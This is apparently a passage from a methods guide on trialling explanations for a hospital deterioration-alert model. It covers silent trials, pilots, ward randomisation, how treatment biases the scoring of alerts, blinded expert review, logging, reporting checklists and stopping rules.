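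No published trial in live care seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to different types of explanation. In September 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* was still calling for prospective studies that document overrides and compare predictions with and without explanations. Researchers therefore have to borrow methods from trials of alerts and other decision support. The deterioration model from the written-case study can serve as the example again.

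### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients but staff see none of its output. The hospital learns how often the model is wrong on its own wards before any alert has influenced treatment. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance, when it ran on new patients. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

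The software should also generate explanations during the silent period. Clinicians can then review the wrong predictions and count how many a colleague could have recognised as wrong from the explanation. If it is only one in ten, the hospital might reasonably decide not to continue. The silent period also shows how soon staff already review the patients who would have triggered an alert.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that no formal guidance exists for silent trials, so hospitals have to decide for themselves how long to run them. If about half of the alerts are wrong, 200 alerts are enough to estimate that share to within 7 percentage points.

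### A supervised pilot

Next, one or two wards start using the alerts, and a senior clinician reviews every overruled alert the same day. This pilot can show that the display is confusing or that nobody opens it, but it is too small to show whether the explanation improves decisions.

Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, present DECIDE-AI, a 27-item checklist for reporting these early studies. They count both clinicians and patients as study participants and make a comparison group optional. They also see value in improving the system during the pilot, if researchers do so safely and report the changes, so that the later trial can test a fixed version.

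DECIDE-AI has no item on interpretability or trust, because the experts who wrote it found no accepted way to measure either. A pilot report could therefore satisfy the whole checklist and include nothing about calibrated reliance, so researchers need to add their own measures of it.

Pilots should also find out how often staff act on alerts. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of a sepsis warning system in which 180 nurses and 107 providers, such as doctors, evaluated 362 alerts. Only 30% of the nurses and 9% of the providers reported that an alert had changed the patient's management. A doctor may have started treatment before the alert arrived, so these figures don't necessarily show underreliance. But if alerts change so few decisions, there are few that even an excellent explanation could improve.

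Staff may also act on part of the advice. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while making sepsis treatment decisions from real patients' records, with an AI system recommending fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the AI but did not seem to affect how often they agreed with it. The clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation. A ward doctor might similarly respond to a deterioration alert by ordering hourly observations but not a transfer to intensive care. The pilot is the time to decide which of these responses will count as accepting the alert.

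The choice of ward also matters. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 emergency and critical-care clinicians. Of these, 75% said they would trust AI for stable ward patients and 47% for deteriorating ones. Darla and colleagues suggest starting with less severely ill patients, though their evidence comes from hypothetical scenarios. A pilot on a ward with such patients is safer, but it will have to run longer because it will produce few correct alerts.

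### Randomising wards or clinicians

The main trial can omit the sham display used in the written-case study and compare the other three: the prediction alone, an attribution over raw codes, and the ontology-grounded explanation. Researchers could randomise patients, clinicians or wards. The best choice depends largely on contamination, which occurs when something learned in one group affects decisions in another.

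If researchers randomise patients, each clinician will see several displays and carry over what they learn from one to the next, as in a crossover study. *A pragmatic parallel arm randomized-controlled trial of a multi-pronged electronic health record-based*, the protocol for a trial on antipsychotic prescribing, avoids this by randomising physicians. The record system labels each physician with a group, so it can show the right version automatically.

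However, clinicians talk to each other, and a nurse who has the explanation may tell a doctor who doesn't that the model is "only counting her old sepsis". *From assessment to improvement of elderly care in general practice* identifies the same problem among family doctors and adds that a doctor may see a patient whom a colleague in the other group has already treated. Since nurses and doctors usually respond to a deteriorating patient together, I would randomise whole wards.

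Staff also move between wards. *Do clinical decision-support reminders for medical providers improve isoniazid preventative therapy prescription* warns that visiting staff could spread what they learned from reminders, which would shrink the measured effect. They could also take a missing reminder to mean that a patient needs no care, which would exaggerate the effect. The second risk is smaller here because every ward gets the alerts and only the explanation differs.

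Researchers can look for signs of contamination after a trial. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, which studied patients with acute kidney injury, tested whether alerts became less effective the longer a hospital had used them, or the more of them a provider had already seen. Neither test was significant (*p* = 0.51 and 0.48). Such tests have little power, so they can't rule out contamination.

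The alternative is a stepped-wedge trial, in which every ward starts with the prediction only and wards add the explanation in random order, perhaps two a month. This suits a hospital that wants every ward to have the explanation eventually. But most of the data with the explanation will come from later months, and outcomes can change over time, so the analysis must compare wards within the same month. In the kidney trial, the main outcome occurred in 16.8% of comparable earlier patients and 26.8% of the control group, apparently because patients were sicker during the COVID-19 pandemic.

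Reliance may also change as staff get used to an explanation. Suppose the explanation at first lowers acceptance of wrong alerts by 12 percentage points, but habituation reduces that benefit to 3. A two-week trial would miss most of this decline. For a benefit that fades, Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular retraining or showing the tool only for selected decisions. Their design with staggered starts and withdrawals would measure habituation separately, but a hospital with 12 wards would have too few wards on each schedule, so a simple parallel trial lasting several months is probably the better choice.

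All wards should use the same alert threshold throughout the test. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* models people who respond less to a system as the share of high-risk predictions rises, because they have limited capacity to act. An explanation might therefore seem less persuasive in a ward with more alerts.

### When treatment makes a right alert look wrong

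A 66-year-old man is recovering from bowel surgery. At 14:00 the model estimates his risk of deterioration at 58% and sends an alert. The explanation lists a rising heart rate, falling blood pressure and long-term steroid treatment. A doctor examines him, suspects an infection, and gives antibiotics and fluids. At 22:00 the patient is stable.

The hospital's database now records that the model predicted high risk, the doctor acted on the prediction and the patient did not deteriorate. If researchers score the alert by the outcome, they will count it as wrong and the doctor as overreliant. If the doctor had dismissed the alert and the patient had gone into septic shock, they would have counted the alert as right and the doctor as underreliant.

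The effect on a whole study can be large. Suppose staff receive 200 alerts, half for patients who would deteriorate without extra treatment and half for patients who would not. Staff act on 80 of the correct alerts and 40 of the false ones, and their treatment prevents deterioration in 40 of those 80 patients.

| | Scored by what would have happened without extra treatment | Scored by the recorded outcome |
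|---|---|---|
| Right alerts | 100 | 60 |
| Right alerts acted on | 80 (80%) | 40 (67%) |
| Wrong alerts | 100 | 140 |
| Wrong alerts acted on | 40 (40%) | 80 (57%) |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.09 | 0.25 |

If treatment had prevented deterioration in 64 of the 80, the apparent d′ would be −0.48, as though staff were more likely to follow wrong alerts than correct ones. More effective treatment therefore makes their judgement look worse.

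A model can also look worse than it is when its alerts lead to more treatment. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, keeping the model's true performance constant. When the probability of treatment had risen by 16 percentage points, the observed share of correct alerts had a relative bias of about 65%.

A harmful model can look accurate for a similar reason. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours, who would have benefited most, no longer get it. They die sooner, as predicted, and the model distinguishes short from long survival better than before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues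 also prove, for a simplified setting, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment has not changed anyone's outcome. A hospital therefore can't judge an alert system only by checking whether it is still accurate.

### Comparing the remedies

Blinded expert review is the most direct remedy for measuring reliance. Two clinicians from another hospital read each patient's record up to the moment of the alert, without seeing the prediction, the explanation or any sign of what staff did next. They judge whether the patient would probably have deteriorated under usual care. For the surgical patient, they would stop reading at 14:00. If they judged that he would probably have deteriorated, the doctor would get credit for acting on a correct alert.

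Reviewers need to see accepted and overruled alerts, along with some patients who had no alert. They should record a judgement before they see anything later in the record. Staff order more tests when they take an alert seriously, so later results would show more evidence of illness for accepted alerts. Reviewers' judgements will sometimes be wrong, and a second reading of some records would show how often they disagree.

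Intermediate outcomes are easier to measure, such as how soon someone examines the patient, repeats the vital signs or calls the emergency team. These happen before treatment has had time to change the patient's outcome. But faster responses to every alert could just mean that staff accept more of them. Researchers can use these measures to assess calibrated reliance only when reviewers have separated right alerts from wrong ones.

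Researchers can avoid labelling alerts by comparing deaths and cardiac arrests between randomised groups, counting all patients on the wards whether or not they had an alert. Transfers to intensive care are a poor measure because a good alert may prompt an earlier transfer. To detect a fall in deaths and arrests from 3% to 2.7%, each group would need about 48,000 patients, even before allowing for similarities between patients on the same ward. Most hospitals can therefore use this comparison only as a check for serious harm.

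Ansari and colleagues consider withholding the model's output for randomly selected patients, which gives accurate estimates but becomes hard to justify once staff depend on the alerts. They propose a statistical correction instead:

true share of right alerts = observed share − (model's effect on the deterioration rate / share of patients with an alert)

The observed share in the example is 60/200, or 30%. If the 200 alerts came from 1,000 patients, 20% of patients had an alert, and preventing 40 deteriorations lowered the rate by 4 percentage points. The corrected share is therefore 0.30 − (−0.04/0.20) = 50%, which is the true figure.

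It is hard to know that treatment prevented 40 deteriorations, because estimating this from ordinary records requires researchers to account for everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, whereas a deterioration model makes new predictions throughout the day. It corrects the total without identifying which alerts were right, so it can help to monitor the model but can't replace expert review in a study of reliance.

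Developers could reduce the ambiguity by stating which treatment a prediction assumes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends models that estimate a patient's outcome under a specified treatment. "58% if treatment stays the same" would be a clearer claim for a doctor to check than "58%" alone.

### What to log and report

For each alert, the system should record:

- the prediction, the explanation exactly as staff saw it, and the versions of the model, the ontology and the mapping between them
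- who received the alert, whether they opened the explanation and how long it stayed on screen
- which parts of the patient's record they looked at next
- what they did and when, including partial responses
- whether they overruled the alert, and why

Time on screen may not reflect reading time, because an explanation can stay open for ten minutes after a nurse walks away. Staff may also open explanations mainly for puzzling patients, so comparing staff who opened them with staff who didn't would mix the effect of the explanation with the difficulty of the case. The main comparison should therefore include everyone in each randomised group.

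*Computer-Based Driving in Dementia Decision Tool With Mail Support* required physicians to give a reason when their decision went against the advice. These reasons are useful data, but requiring them makes rejecting advice more work than accepting it, which could raise acceptance in every group. Asking for a reason after a random sample of both accepted and overruled alerts would spread the work more evenly.

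Alert logs don't record errors of omission. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, argue that clinicians may treat a missing alert as reassurance, and that an incident report would then describe only the clinician's oversight and not mention the AI. They offer a theory without data, but it is worth testing here because an explanation that makes the system seem more competent might also make a missing alert more reassuring. Researchers can compare how often staff in each group check patients who have no alerts.

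*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the CONSORT checklist for reporting randomised trials. Researchers should report the algorithm's version, how they handled poor or missing inputs, how outputs contributed to decisions, and any analysis of errors. Liu and colleagues do not name explanations in any of the items, but they count heatmaps among a system's outputs, so an ontology-grounded explanation should count as an output too.

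The *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since updated the general checklist, which now has 30 items and a section on open science. There seems to be no matching update of CONSORT-AI, and *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, from October 2026, still refers to the 2020 extension. For now, researchers should use the 2025 checklist together with the 14 items from the 2020 extension.

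### Updates, drift and when to stop

An ontology update can change an explanation without changing the prediction. If a new release of SNOMED CT moves a concept to a different parent, the software may add that concept's contribution to a different disease. Before each update, the hospital should run the old and new versions on the same few hundred past patients and compare both the predictions and the top three concepts in each explanation. It is best to freeze all versions during the trial. If an urgent fix is unavoidable, every ward should get it on the same day.

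*Just Trial Once* (2025) proposes a way to predict a new model's effect from an earlier trial that randomised groups of users to other models. This could spare hospitals a new trial after every model update. A change to the explanations would probably still need its own test, even if the predictions stayed the same.

To detect drift in reliance, reviewers can judge whether each alert in a random monthly sample was right, and analysts can track how often staff act on the right and wrong ones. If both rates rise, staff are accepting alerts more readily. If both fall, staff may be tired of the alerts. With 25 wrong alerts a month and 40% of them accepted, the monthly acceptance rate has a standard error of about 10 points, so a jump in a single month is weak evidence of drift. Pooling three months of data reduces the standard error to about 6 points. A similar change on the prediction-only wards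 would suggest that the explanation isn't the cause.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice, so each hospital has to set its own stopping rules. An independent committee should agree on them before the trial starts. I would include at least these:

- Pause the explanation immediately if a mapping fault attributes diseases to patients who don't have them, or if reviewers conclude that it contributed to serious harm.
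- Withdraw it if, at a planned interim analysis, staff who see it overrule right alerts more often than the prediction-only group by more than the agreed margin.
- End the trial early if staff hardly ever open the explanation, even after changes to the display.

A fall in the share of alerts followed by deterioration should prompt an expert review rather than an automatic shutdown, because effective treatment also lowers that share. If the predictions are still sound, wards can withdraw the explanations but keep the alerts, returning to the prediction-only display the same day.
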